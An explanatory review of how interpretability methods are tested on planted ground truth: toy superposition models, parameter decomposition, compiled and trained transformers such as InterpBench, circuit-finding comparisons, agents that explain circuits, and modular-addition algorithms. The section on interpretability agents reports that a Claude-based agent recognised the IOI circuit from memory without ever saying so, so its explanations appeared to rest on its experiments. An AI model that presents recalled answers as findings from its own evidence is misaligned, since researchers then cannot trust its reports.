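D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

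Here Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to length 1. For the pentagon, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²), or 2/5. In a larger network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the values clustered at a few fractions such as 1/2 and 2/5, each corresponding to a particular shape. Elhage and colleagues suspected that some of this neat geometry was specific to the toy model and thought it "very unclear" what would generalize to real networks.

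The arrangement also depends on which features occur together. SynthSAEBench's directions do not reflect this. Features that always fire together end up at right angles if there is room, and side by side if there isn't. Features that never fire together end up opposite each other. When features are less sparse, two that always fire together can merge into one direction halfway between them. In one experiment with three such pairs, all three merged once each feature was active on about a quarter of inputs. The list of six planted features is then the wrong answer key for the representation, which has only three directions.

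### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition looks for parts of W, whereas a sparse autoencoder trained on h would look for the five directions of the pentagon. The aim is to write a network's weights as a sum of parts that each do one job, so that researchers can study what the network computes as well as what it represents. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) asked that the parts add up to the original weights, that as few as possible be needed on any one input, and that each be simple.

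The toy model is a good place to test this because it has an obvious best split:

W = W₁e₁ᵀ + W₂e₂ᵀ + … + W_n e_nᵀ

Here e_c is the list with a 1 in place c and 0 elsewhere, so each part is W with every column but one set to zero. If only feature c is active, its part alone gives almost the same output as W. Each part also has rank one, the simplest form a nonzero matrix can take, meaning that it reads from a single direction and writes to a single direction. Standard tools such as singular value decomposition can't produce this split because they return at most as many parts as W has dimensions, which is two for the pentagon, and the right answer is five.

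Braun and colleagues called their method attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). On each batch of inputs, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each part matters, keeps only the top few, and trains those to reproduce the network's output. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey replaced it within months. Their method, which Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, abbreviate to SPD, starts from rank-one parts and drops the gradient estimates. A small network predicts an importance g between 0 and 1 for each part on each input. SPD then multiplies the part by

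m = g + (1 − g) r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with importance 1 stays intact, and a part with importance 0 can shrink by any amount. Training keeps the output unchanged under these random cuts and also pushes every g towards 0, so a part keeps a high importance only if cutting it does damage.

Both papers compare the recovered parts with the true columns in direction (average cosine similarity) and length (recovered length divided by true length). A perfect result is 1 on both measures.

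| Method | Toy model | Direction | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| APD | 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| APD | 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 |
| SPD | 5 features, 2 dimensions | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| SPD | 40 features, 10 dimensions | 1.000 | 1.010 |

On the pentagon, APD's parts point in the right directions but are about a tenth too short. Braun and colleagues also call training there "very brittle", and they had to change how they computed each part's importance to get this result.

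A harder test inserts an identity matrix, which passes its input on unchanged, between the two halves of the toy model. The correct decomposition splits this matrix into two parts that are nearly always in use. A method that looks only at activations might instead split it into five, one per feature. But five full-strength parts, one for each direction of the pentagon, add up to 2.5 times the identity. Scaled down to the correct sum, each part passes on only 2/5 of its own feature, and every input needs several parts. SPD found the two correct parts along with the five columns of W, and APD failed.

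These results are about as good as any on a ground-truth task, but the test is easier than it looks. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) notes that the toy model's features overlap but its circuits do not, because each weight in W serves only one feature. Circuits in a real model very probably share weights. As an alternative, the paper trains the network to output random mixtures of its inputs, so that the weights for different inputs overlap.

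The test is also partly circular. The "correct" parts count as correct because they are minimal and simple, and the methods optimise for those properties. Recovering the columns shows that the optimisation works, but not whether a network's real mechanisms are minimal and simple.

### Compressed computation

Computation in superposition is distinct from storing features in superposition. It means computing more nonlinear functions than the network has neurons, by sharing neurons among functions that are rarely needed together. Braun and colleagues tested APD on a second toy model that seemed to compute this way.

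The network has 100 sparse inputs, each between −1 and 1 when active, and 50 ReLU neurons. Its target is

y_i = x_i + ReLU(x_i)

A fixed random matrix E maps the inputs into a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions, and Eᵀ reads out the answer. The stream can carry the x_i part of the target directly to the output, so the neurons only have to compute the 100 ReLUs. With 50 neurons, the obvious strategy is to compute 50 of the functions, one per neuron, and ignore the rest. An ignored function has an average squared error of 1/6 when its input is active, so the average over all 100 is 1/12, or 0.083. The trained network had a lower error than this, which looked like evidence that the functions were sharing neurons.

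APD split the neurons' input and output weights into roughly one part per function. SPD did the same for the input weights but treated the output weights as a single block of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that APD's split of the output weights was wrong, probably because the number of active parts was badly chosen. They may well be right, since the argument about the identity matrix also applies here: 50 neurons don't leave enough dimensions for 100 separate parts. But they also write that they were originally unsure which answer was correct, so there was no known answer against which to check either method's result for the output weights.

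The assumption about the network itself turned out to be doubtful as well. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, a result they first announced in a June 2025 post of the same title, traced the good loss to the residual stream. The 100 random directions in E overlap slightly, typically by about 0.03, so what arrives at the far end of the stream is not x but x − Mx, with

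M = I − EᵀE

The neurons have to produce ReLU(x) + Mx to match the target. The Mx term is an unintended part of the task that adds a small amount of every other input to each output.

Bhagat and colleagues rebuilt the model as a single layer trained on ReLU(x) + Mx so that they could vary M. With M set to zero, the network no longer beat the baseline loss of 0.083 on sparse inputs. With a random M, it beat the baseline again, and a larger M lowered the loss further, up to a point. To test whether the mixing had only helped training find a good solution, they took a network trained with M and continued training it without M. Its loss went straight back to the baseline.

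The neurons mostly used the leak in the residual stream instead. The directions they read from and write to lie largely in the 50-dimensional space where M is strongest, one dimension per neuron, and the network makes little use of the other 50. A hand-built solution derived from M alone also beats the baseline, though it performs worse than the trained network. Bhagat and colleagues say that they have not fully reverse-engineered the model, which is why they qualify their conclusion with "probably".

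Braun and colleagues suspected that what their model did might differ from computation in superposition, but they could not determine whether it did, so they called it "compressed computation" to avoid confusion.

The parts found by decomposition reproduce the network's weights, and removing the parts for inactive inputs does little harm. But a split of the input weights into 100 parts follows almost automatically from having 100 sparse inputs in a stream with more than enough dimensions to hold them. One would expect much the same split whether the neurons were sharing ReLUs or fitting M. The test therefore can't show that APD or SPD recovers computations in superposition, which was its purpose.

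### From toy models to a language model

Random cuts seldom hit on the most harmful combination. For example, if two parts push the output in opposite directions and cancel out, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one does damage. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) added a search for the most harmful cuts among the parts classified as unimportant, and called the resulting method adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD).

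Bushnaq and colleagues also discuss a hand-designed network on which their main penalty would fail. It packs 64 rank-one circuits into layers of width 21, in groups of eight that share the same starting or ending neurons. The eight circuits in each group sum to a rank-one matrix. Since only one circuit is active at a time, a decomposition with one part per group uses one part per input, just as a decomposition into the 64 circuits would. To split up such groups, VPD also penalizes parts that are active often. They saw signs of the same problem in practice, in parts that seemed to do two unrelated jobs.

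VPD was applied mainly to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition has about 10,000 parts in use, of which 205 matter at an average token. When the search for harmful cuts ran for 20 steps, the model's predictions stayed recognisable, with a divergence of 0.83 from the original (0 would be identical). At 160 steps the divergence was 25. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, which is reasonable, but without an answer key it is hard to say how much robustness is enough. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports that these methods reach models of about 100 million parameters. The Gemma 2 models for which open sparse autoencoders exist are at least ten times larger.

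*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) describes a positive control using a toy model deliberately built with several mechanisms that do the same job. The decomposition missed many of them because it penalises the number of parts, which rewards dropping duplicates. This failure matters if the aim is to find everything in a model that could produce some behaviour.

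*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) scores individual weights in a toy network built to separate useful weights from those that exist only because features overlap. The ground truth for each weight is the change in loss from removing it alone. If two weights do the same job, removing either one may not change the loss, so the ground truth would wrongly count both as useless.

### Are neurons readable as they are?

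All these tests assume that real networks mix features together in roughly the way the toy models do. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputed this in October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata had helped find the circuit that first illustrated superposition, in the image classifier InceptionV1, where information about cars appeared to spread into neurons for dogs. Cammarata now calls that a misreading, because no later neuron recovers the supposed hidden combination.

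His main evidence is a retrained InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret. He finds that 99 to 100% are easy to interpret in a version with ordinary improvements to the architecture and the same size and training data. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered coarser concepts, such as cars in general, and did not mix unrelated concepts.

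In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's strong positive and strong negative activations, taken separately) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He thinks many apparent mixtures come from neurons that start with one meaning and expand from it during training. One neuron began with the letters "iy", then extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself". He notes that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job.

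*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's November follow-up, reports measurements on a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Most neurons had a single or clearly dominant role. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a second model used the descriptions to predict whether the neuron would fire on a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text. Activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing a neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons do have unrelated meanings.

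These numbers are not equally strong evidence. Telling the passages that most activate a neuron from random text is easy, since a rough topic is often enough, and Heap and colleagues found that descriptions of autoencoder latents can score well even in randomised networks. The 73% is better evidence because it concerns the neuron's effect on the model, though it applies to strong activations. Small changes in loss, such as the 2.9%, can matter a lot. In the small language model of Bushnaq and colleagues, random cuts raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.84, just under 5%, which returned the model to the level it had reached after 27% of its training. The two models are too different to convert the 2.9% into a share of training in the same way, but it is not obviously negligible.

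The replies were mixed. Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also disputes Cammarata's claim, as IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because describing a system's parts doesn't necessarily explain what the system does. For example, engineers can describe every transistor in the MOS 6502 processor, but those descriptions would not explain how Donkey Kong works.

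In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) objects more specifically that the results depend on the texts Goodfire used. People want interpretability for behaviour that surprises them, so the writer asks for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. A neuron could look interpretable on ordinary text and still do something unrelated on these inputs.

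Superposition would still exist even if individual neurons were readable. Bushnaq and colleagues' language model has 3,072 neurons in each of its four layers, all writing to a 768-dimensional residual stream. If those 12,288 neurons stood for different things, their directions in the stream would have to overlap. Cammarata's evidence is about whether single neurons mix unrelated concepts, so tests of methods that read the residual stream, as many sparse autoencoders do, would still be useful even if he were entirely right.

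The toy model is also consistent with part of his account. When its features are dense and correlated, they merge into a broader feature, much like his coarse car neuron in a small network. Unrelated features share space only when they are sparse enough. The dispute is therefore partly about how sparse a real model's features are and how strongly they are correlated, neither of which anyone has measured.

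If Cammarata is right about neurons, benchmarks that mix unrelated features at random are harder than a transformer's MLP layers, and a method's failure on them would be weaker evidence that it fails on those layers. Any new method would also have to improve on the plain neurons, which need no extra training. If he is wrong, the benchmarks stay relevant, and the neuron audit fails to detect mixing. Researchers could test the audit on the small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained to compute absolute values in superposition. Those neurons are known to mix features, so an audit that found no mixing would fail this positive control.

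## Transformers compiled from known programs

Training determines how a toy network computes, which is why Braun and colleagues could not be sure what their "compressed computation" network was doing. Researchers know how a compiled transformer computes because they wrote the program its weights come from. Compiled transformers are therefore well suited to testing methods that look for circuits.

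### From a program to weights

The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations match what a transformer can do. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed it in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). Elementwise operations change each position separately, as an MLP does. "Select" compares pairs of positions and marks which ones each position reads from, and "aggregate" averages a value over the marked positions. One select and one aggregate together correspond to an attention head.

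A standard example, frac_prevs, gives at each position the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x:

is_x = (tokens == "x")

prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)

frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)

Here "tokens" is the input and "indices" is the list of positions. On the input x, a, c, x, the first line gives 1, 0, 0, 1. For each position, the second line marks that position and all earlier ones. The third line averages the 1s and 0s over the marked positions, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

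*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced the compiler, which turns a program into transformer weights. The compiler first graphs the program's operations and works out which values each one can take. It then builds a block of weights for each operation, assigns the blocks to layers, gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, and writes out the weight matrices.

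The compiled frac_prevs model has two layers and a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve of these hold the input: the token, its position and a constant 1. The other two hold is_x and frac_prevs. The first attention block does nothing. The first MLP is a lookup table that writes 1 into the is_x dimension wherever the token is x. The second attention block computes frac_prevs, and the second MLP does nothing.

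An attention head scores every position and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, with each weight proportional to e raised to the score. By default, Tracr gives marked positions a score of 100 and unmarked ones 0. (A marker at the start of the input gets 50, so the head reads from it only when nothing else is marked.) At the last position of x, a, c, x, all four letters score 100, so each gets a weight of 1/4, and the head writes

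1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 + 1/4 × 0 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2

into the frac_prevs dimension.

Researchers can use a compiled model like this one to settle questions that remain open for real models. After the first MLP, for example, the residual stream encodes "this token is x" twice, once among the input dimensions and once in is_x. A probe could read either copy, but the attention head averages only the one in is_x, so a method meant to find what the model uses should pick that one.

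### Which connections belong to the circuit

Even when the program is known, the list of connections in the circuit depends on how researchers test them. The usual test is ablation, which means replacing an activation with something uninformative and checking whether the output changes.

The attention head in frac_prevs reads each token's position directly from the input. If researchers set this connection to zero, the head can no longer distinguish earlier tokens from later ones, and the output is wrong. If they instead swap in the connection's value from another input, the output stays the same, because each position is encoded identically in every input. The connection therefore counts as part of the circuit only under the first test.

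This had skewed an earlier comparison by Conmy and colleagues, who developed the circuit-finding method ACDC. They tried three methods on this model and another compiled one, and none fully recovered the circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) traces the shortfall to the answer key, which listed the connections that matter when ablating with zeros, although the methods ablated by swapping. With a key based on swaps, all three methods recovered both circuits perfectly. Either key can be right, depending on whether working out the positions counts as part of the task.

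### Training a natural network around a known circuit

A perfect score on a compiled model is weak evidence for a method. The model has mostly zero weights and no superposition, and it keeps each variable on its own axis, where one can find it by looking at the residual stream. Lindner and colleagues therefore call such tests a "minimum bar". They also note that a method could fail on compiled models because it relies on something that only real models have.

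Lindner and colleagues tried to make their models more natural by training a matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. This worked well for frac_prevs, which went from 14 dimensions to 6 with almost no loss. The matrix dropped the dimensions for the irrelevant letters and let those for the positions overlap. Compression also made a model that sorts numbers more natural, but the program no longer described it exactly. The model stayed almost perfectly accurate, yet its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the originals. The compiled version had used a separate dimension for each place a number could move to, while the compressed one seemed to store the place as a single quantity.

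Gupta and colleagues designed InterpBench to avoid this. They take an ordinary transformer, assign each variable of the program to one of its attention heads or MLPs, and train it to keep to that assignment. One loss rewards correct answers. A second, the interchange loss, compares the compiled model M_H with the network in training M_L when both undergo the same swap:

interchange loss = sum over b, s of Loss( IntInv(M_H, b, s, V), IntInv(M_L, b, s, Π(V)) )

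Here b and s are the base and source inputs, V is a program variable, and Π(V) is the component assigned to it. Suppose the base is a, a, c, x and the source is x, a, c, x. When the source's value of is_x replaces the base's, the compiled model answers as if the first letter had been x, and the trained network has to do the same.

This loss alone is not enough, because computing it only involves swapping the values of components that have an assigned variable. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a program that computes 3x + 2 and a network with three nodes, only one of which belongs to the circuit. Suppose that node computes 3x, the other two compute x and 2 − x, and the network adds up all three, so its answer is always right. If the input is 1 and the circuit node's value is replaced with its value for an input of 5, the answer changes from 5 to 17, which matches the program. The interchange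 loss is therefore zero. But making the same replacement only in the node that computes x changes the answer from 5 to 9, so a node outside the supposed circuit affects the output.

The strictness loss penalizes this:

strictness loss = sum over b, s of Loss( y_b, IntInv(M_L, b, s, U) )

Here U is a component with no assigned variable, and y_b is the correct answer for the base input, which the network must still give after U is swapped. When Gupta and colleagues trained networks without this loss, components outside the circuit often affected the output. With the loss, those components had zero or close to zero effect in all 16 models the team examined in detail. The largest effect was in frac_prevs, where swapping one outside component changed 9% of the answers.

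The original loss swaps one outside component at a time, so it could miss effects that appear only when two components are swapped together. For models added later, Gupta and colleagues swapped a random half of the outside components at once.

InterpBench has 86 models. Most implement small programs, some generated by GPT-4 and others taken from an existing collection, TracrBench. The only other task is a simplified version of indirect object identification (IOI), which means completing a sentence like "Ann and Bob had lunch, and Ann handed the bill to" with "Bob". The main evaluation uses 16 of the program-based models.

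To check whether the InterpBench networks are realistic, Gupta and colleagues also trained networks on the same tasks in the ordinary way. For the frac_prevs task, they compared the distribution of weights in one MLP matrix. The divergence from the ordinary network was 0.16 for the InterpBench network and 6.87 for the compiled one, where 0 would mean identical distributions. They also ran ACDC at different thresholds, removed the components it rejected, and measured the remaining accuracy. Across five tasks, the correlation with the ordinary networks' accuracies averaged 0.80 for the InterpBench networks and 0.57 for the compiled ones. The InterpBench networks are therefore realistic for their size, but each is tiny and performs a single task.

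### Five ways of finding a circuit

When a model has no planted circuit, researchers compare circuit-finding methods on circuits that people worked out by hand, such as the one for IOI in GPT-2 small. These circuits are unreliable reference answers. Gupta and colleagues found components outside the published IOI circuit that mattered more than some components inside it. Swapping the first MLP, which the circuit's discoverers did not study, changed the answer 99.9% of the time. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a larger test suite, scores circuits by how faithfully they reproduce the full model's behaviour.

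On InterpBench, methods can be scored against the true connections. Each method ranks the connections, and its score is the probability that a random true connection ranks above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The third column below gives the probability that a random ACDC score is higher than a random score from the other method, with ties counting as half.

| Method | How it decides | ACDC scores higher | p-value |
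|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Works backwards from the output, ablating one connection at a time and dropping those that matter little | – | – |
| Node subnetwork probing | Learns by gradient descent which components to keep, with a penalty for keeping many | 74% | 0.0004 |
| Edge subnetwork probing | Does the same for connections | 54% | 0.03 |
| Edge attribution patching | Estimates the effect of ablating every connection from gradients | 91% | 0.00006 |
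| The same with integrated gradients | Averages the gradients over several points between two inputs | 56% | 0.10 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that ACDC is significantly better than both kinds of subnetwork probing and statistically indistinguishable from attribution patching with integrated gradients. Their results look more like a three-way tie for first between ACDC, edge-level subnetwork probing, and attribution patching with integrated gradients. ACDC's lead over edge-level subnetwork probing is slightly smaller than its lead over integrated gradients, and a p-value of 0.03 is weak evidence in a study that compares ten pairs of methods. Plain attribution patching is clearly last.

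Plain attribution patching may have come last partly because of the benchmark. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks until every swap gave the right result. Plain attribution patching and subnetwork probing rely on gradients, unlike ACDC. The ranking may still be right, since plain attribution patching has known problems on other models too. But the small gradients weaken the paper's claim that InterpBench is a "worst-case analysis", meaning that a method that fails on it will not give faithful results on state-of-the-art language models. A method that needs larger gradients could work better on an ordinary network.

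On most tasks, ACDC found the circuit at least as well in the compiled models as in the trained ones, so testing it only on compiled models would have made it look somewhat better than it is.

### Agents that explain circuits

After finding a circuit, researchers still have to explain what its parts do. They have begun to give this work to language-model agents, which run experiments on each component and describe it. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built such an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and tested it on six circuits from published papers. Its descriptions agreed fairly well with those of the human researchers.

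They then asked Claude about the IOI circuit without letting it run anything. It listed the circuit's attention heads by layer and number and gave each one's role. A reader of the results would not have noticed that Claude recognised the task, because it had never said so during the analysis and most of its explanations did not use the original paper's terms. For other circuits, it could often guess a plausible mechanism from the task alone.

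To find out how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues scrambled its experimental results by degrees:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Accuracy on IOI barely changed at lower values of α but dropped substantially above 0.7, so the agent was using the evidence, at least in part. The stable accuracy at lower values is harder to interpret, because the agent may have relied on memory or understood the evidence despite the noise.

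The human answers were sometimes wrong too. One published circuit includes a "previous-token head", but on 150 ordinary texts this head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

Planted circuits help with both problems. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) turned 84 InterpBench models into a benchmark called AgenticInterpBench. It left out IOI because agents might have memorized it. The paper used the programs to label each of 163 components with one of five roles and a short description. For example, in frac_prevs, the first MLP is labeled an "indicator" and the attention head an "aggregator".

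The agent receives the circuit and five examples of inputs and outputs. For each component, it makes observations, proposes a hypothesis and tests it with an intervention, trying up to three hypotheses. On frac_prevs, the agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, found that the first MLP's output was nearly the same for every letter except x, for which it was very different. It hypothesized that the MLP detects x, and replaced the output for an x with the output for another letter. The transformer then behaved almost exactly as if the letter itself had changed.

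| Score | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Quality of component descriptions | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct description of the task | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Code that ran without errors | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

The role scores are less impressive than they look, because an agent that always guessed the more common role for each type of component would score 0.64 without running any experiments. Of the 120 MLPs in the benchmark, 72 are mappers, and of the 43 attention heads, 32 are aggregators.

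The task descriptions have a similar weakness, because the examples often reveal the task. Khan and colleagues also ran Claude Code, a general coding agent, on 31 of the tasks without prescribing a procedure. It intervened on the model in only 15 cases and never loaded the model in 4, yet it described the task correctly as often as the structured agent did.

The component descriptions are the best of the three measures because they concern what happens inside the network. But skipping the causal tests lowered these scores by only 0.01 to 0.07, depending on the model, so a good part of the score seems to come from plausible guesses. Haklay and colleagues found the same problem with published circuits. Planting the circuit makes memorised answers less likely, but an agent can still guess.

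The ranking also changed on a natural circuit. Khan and colleagues tested three of the models on a ten-component circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, using their own interventions to establish the reference answers. Claude explained eight components correctly, GPT-5.4 six and Gemini only one, although Gemini had written the best descriptions of the planted circuits. Gemini often described a signal that only correlated with the answer as a cause. Ten components is a small sample, but a gap of eight to one is hard to explain by chance.

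### Is the planted circuit the only right answer?

All these scores assume that a network has one correct circuit and one correct explanation of it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

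They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still computed XOR when everything else was deleted, and found 85 that did so perfectly. They then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, and found an average of 536 consistent readings per circuit.

There are so many readings because the function a neuron appears to compute depends on the threshold for counting it as "on". Suppose a neuron's values for the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) are 0, 0.5, 0.6 and 1.2. If the threshold is 0.3, the neuron computes OR. If it is 0.55, the neuron copies the first input, and if it is 1, the neuron computes AND. Later neurons rule out some of these readings, but many remain.

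Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction. They started from two algorithms for XOR and used interchange interventions to look for neurons that matched each algorithm's steps. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, 159 in total.

When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once lowered the number, at least up to four gates. Language models are far larger and are trained on far more tasks, so it is hard to say which effect would be stronger.

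Some of this multiplicity comes from loose criteria for counting circuits. Adding one harmless connection to a circuit produces a second circuit, and a circuit only has to give the right yes-or-no answer. The two algorithms are more troubling because interchange interventions, which are among the strictest tests in common use, could not distinguish them.

Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the components it leaves out. The strictness loss imposes much the same requirement during training, and it rules out some models that the interchange loss allows. In frac_prevs, for example, suppose the attention head also gives weight to the start marker, so that on x, a, c, x it writes 2/5 at the last position instead of 2/4, and the last MLP adds the missing 0.1. Swapping the head's output still gives the answer the program predicts, because the last MLP recalculates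 its correction, so the interchange loss does not penalize this model. The strictness loss does, because the program assigns nothing to the last MLP, yet swapping in that MLP's output from x, x, x, x, where the correction is 0.2, changes the answer from 0.5 to 0.6.

Strict training therefore leaves little room for rival circuits, if researchers test them with swaps and treat heads and MLPs as whole units. It doesn't determine how a head computes its output, or guarantee that the planted circuit works alone, which is how Méloux and colleagues tested their circuits. When Gupta and colleagues replaced everything outside the frac_prevs circuit with average values, none of the outputs stayed within 0.05 of the original. About 84% stayed within 0.25, a wide margin for a number between 0 and 1. Most of the classification models did much better, with accuracies from 63% to 100%. Gupta and colleagues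 point out that replacing so many activations at once can put any network in a state unlike those it was trained on. That is a fair defence, but a planted circuit that passes tests with swaps may still fail when tested alone.

An ordinary network has had no strict training, so it may well contain several good circuits for one task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports circuits in Pythia language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters that differ in structure but are functionally interchangeable. If that is typical, the choice between them matters little. However, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that varying seven reasonable analysis choices produced circuits that were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) finds that alternative circuits are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high.

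*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) also proves that, under certain conditions, two circuits with little overlap can both preserve a transformer's accuracy on a task. The main condition is that the two sets of connections contribute almost equally to the output, so the theorem does not establish how common such redundancy is.

A high score on InterpBench therefore shows that a method can find a circuit when the model has essentially one. The score doesn't show whether, in a model with two circuits for the same task, the method would return one of them, both, or a mixture that matches neither. Testing this would require a benchmark of models with two such circuits planted.

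## Arithmetic, where the answer is known but the method is not

Anyone can check whether a network has added two numbers correctly, but a correct sum doesn't show how the network computed it. Arithmetic is therefore a good test of whether researchers can recover a procedure that nobody built into the network, and of how much evidence they need to tell one procedure from another.

### Addition modulo 113

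In addition modulo 113, results wrap round to 0 at 113, as hours do at 12. So 100 + 30 gives 17, because 130 − 113 = 17. For *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorised its training pairs, but it needed about 10,000 passes through them before it could add pairs it had never seen. Researchers use the term "grokking" for this delayed generalisation.

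The network had learned to add by rotating. It places each number n on a circle at the angle 2πkn/113, where the whole number k, called a frequency, sets how many times n goes round the circle on its way from 0 to 113. This network used five such circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Writing w for 2πk/113, the attention and MLP layers combine the positions of a and b according to two school identities:

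cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The output layer then scores each candidate answer c by a sum over the five frequencies:

score(c) = Σ_k α_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The weights α_k are similar in size, so this example sets them all to 1, with a = 100 and b = 30. For c = 17, a + b − c is 113, so every angle is a whole number of turns, all five cosines are 1, and the score is 5. For c = 18, a + b − c is 112, and the cosines are 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, which add up to a score of −1.97.

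A single circle would not separate the candidates well. With k = 14 alone, c = 25 scores 0.998, because its angle is just over 13 full turns. With the other four frequencies included, its total is only 1.40. After 17, the highest totals are 2.59, for 1 and 33.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by replacing or deleting parts of the network. If the account is right, the network should perform at least as well without the parts the account leaves out, and very badly without the parts it includes.

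| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 MLP neurons with formulas in sines and cosines of one frequency | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the parts of those formulas that depend on cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) | 0.00000006 |
| Keep only the five key frequencies in the output scores | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the 10 directions from which the output layer reads these sines and cosines | 0.00000012 |
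| Delete those 10 directions | 5.27 |

Guessing at random would give a loss of about 4.73, so without the 10 directions the network does worse than guessing. Deleting any one key frequency from the output also raised the loss considerably, while deleting any other frequency did not. This is about as complete as ablation evidence gets, though it is stronger for the output layer than for how the attention heads and neurons produce the products in the identities.

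A sixth frequency was also prominent in the vectors for the numbers, but later parts of the network made little use of it.

Nanda and colleagues also used the account to study training, by measuring how well the network would do at each stage if it could use only its five final frequencies. This measure began to improve between about pass 1,400 and pass 9,400, while the loss on unseen pairs was still flat. The network had been building the general solution gradually, and its performance on unseen pairs jumped when it shed what it had memorised.

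### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed that some small transformers do not add this way. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. A network with ordinary attention used the rotation method, which they call the Clock algorithm. In another network, they fixed the attention to weight every position equally. That network also reached perfect accuracy and placed the numbers on circles, but it combined them differently.

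The Clock algorithm has to multiply, which attention makes possible because its weights depend on the input. The alternative, which Zhong and colleagues named the Pizza algorithm, starts by averaging the two points:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × ( cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2) )

On any one circle, pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on the same line through the centre. The network only has to work out which line, or which pair of opposite pizza slices, the midpoint lies in. ReLU neurons can do this because they can compute absolute values, and |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, which turns the half-angle into the full angle of a + b. For a single frequency, the scores are

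Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is a weakness because when a and b lie opposite each other, their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which gives no information about the sum. On an ordinary clock face, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 both have the centre as their midpoint, although the sums are 8 and 10. Using several circles helps, since a pair that is opposite on one circle is usually not opposite on another.

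The factor also distinguishes the algorithms. Suppose a Pizza network added modulo 113 with the same five frequencies as before. Both 65 + 65 and 100 + 30 give 17. The Clock algorithm would give 17 a score of 5 in both cases, but the Pizza algorithm would give it 5 for the first sum and 3.15 for the second, because 100 and 30 are further apart on the circles.

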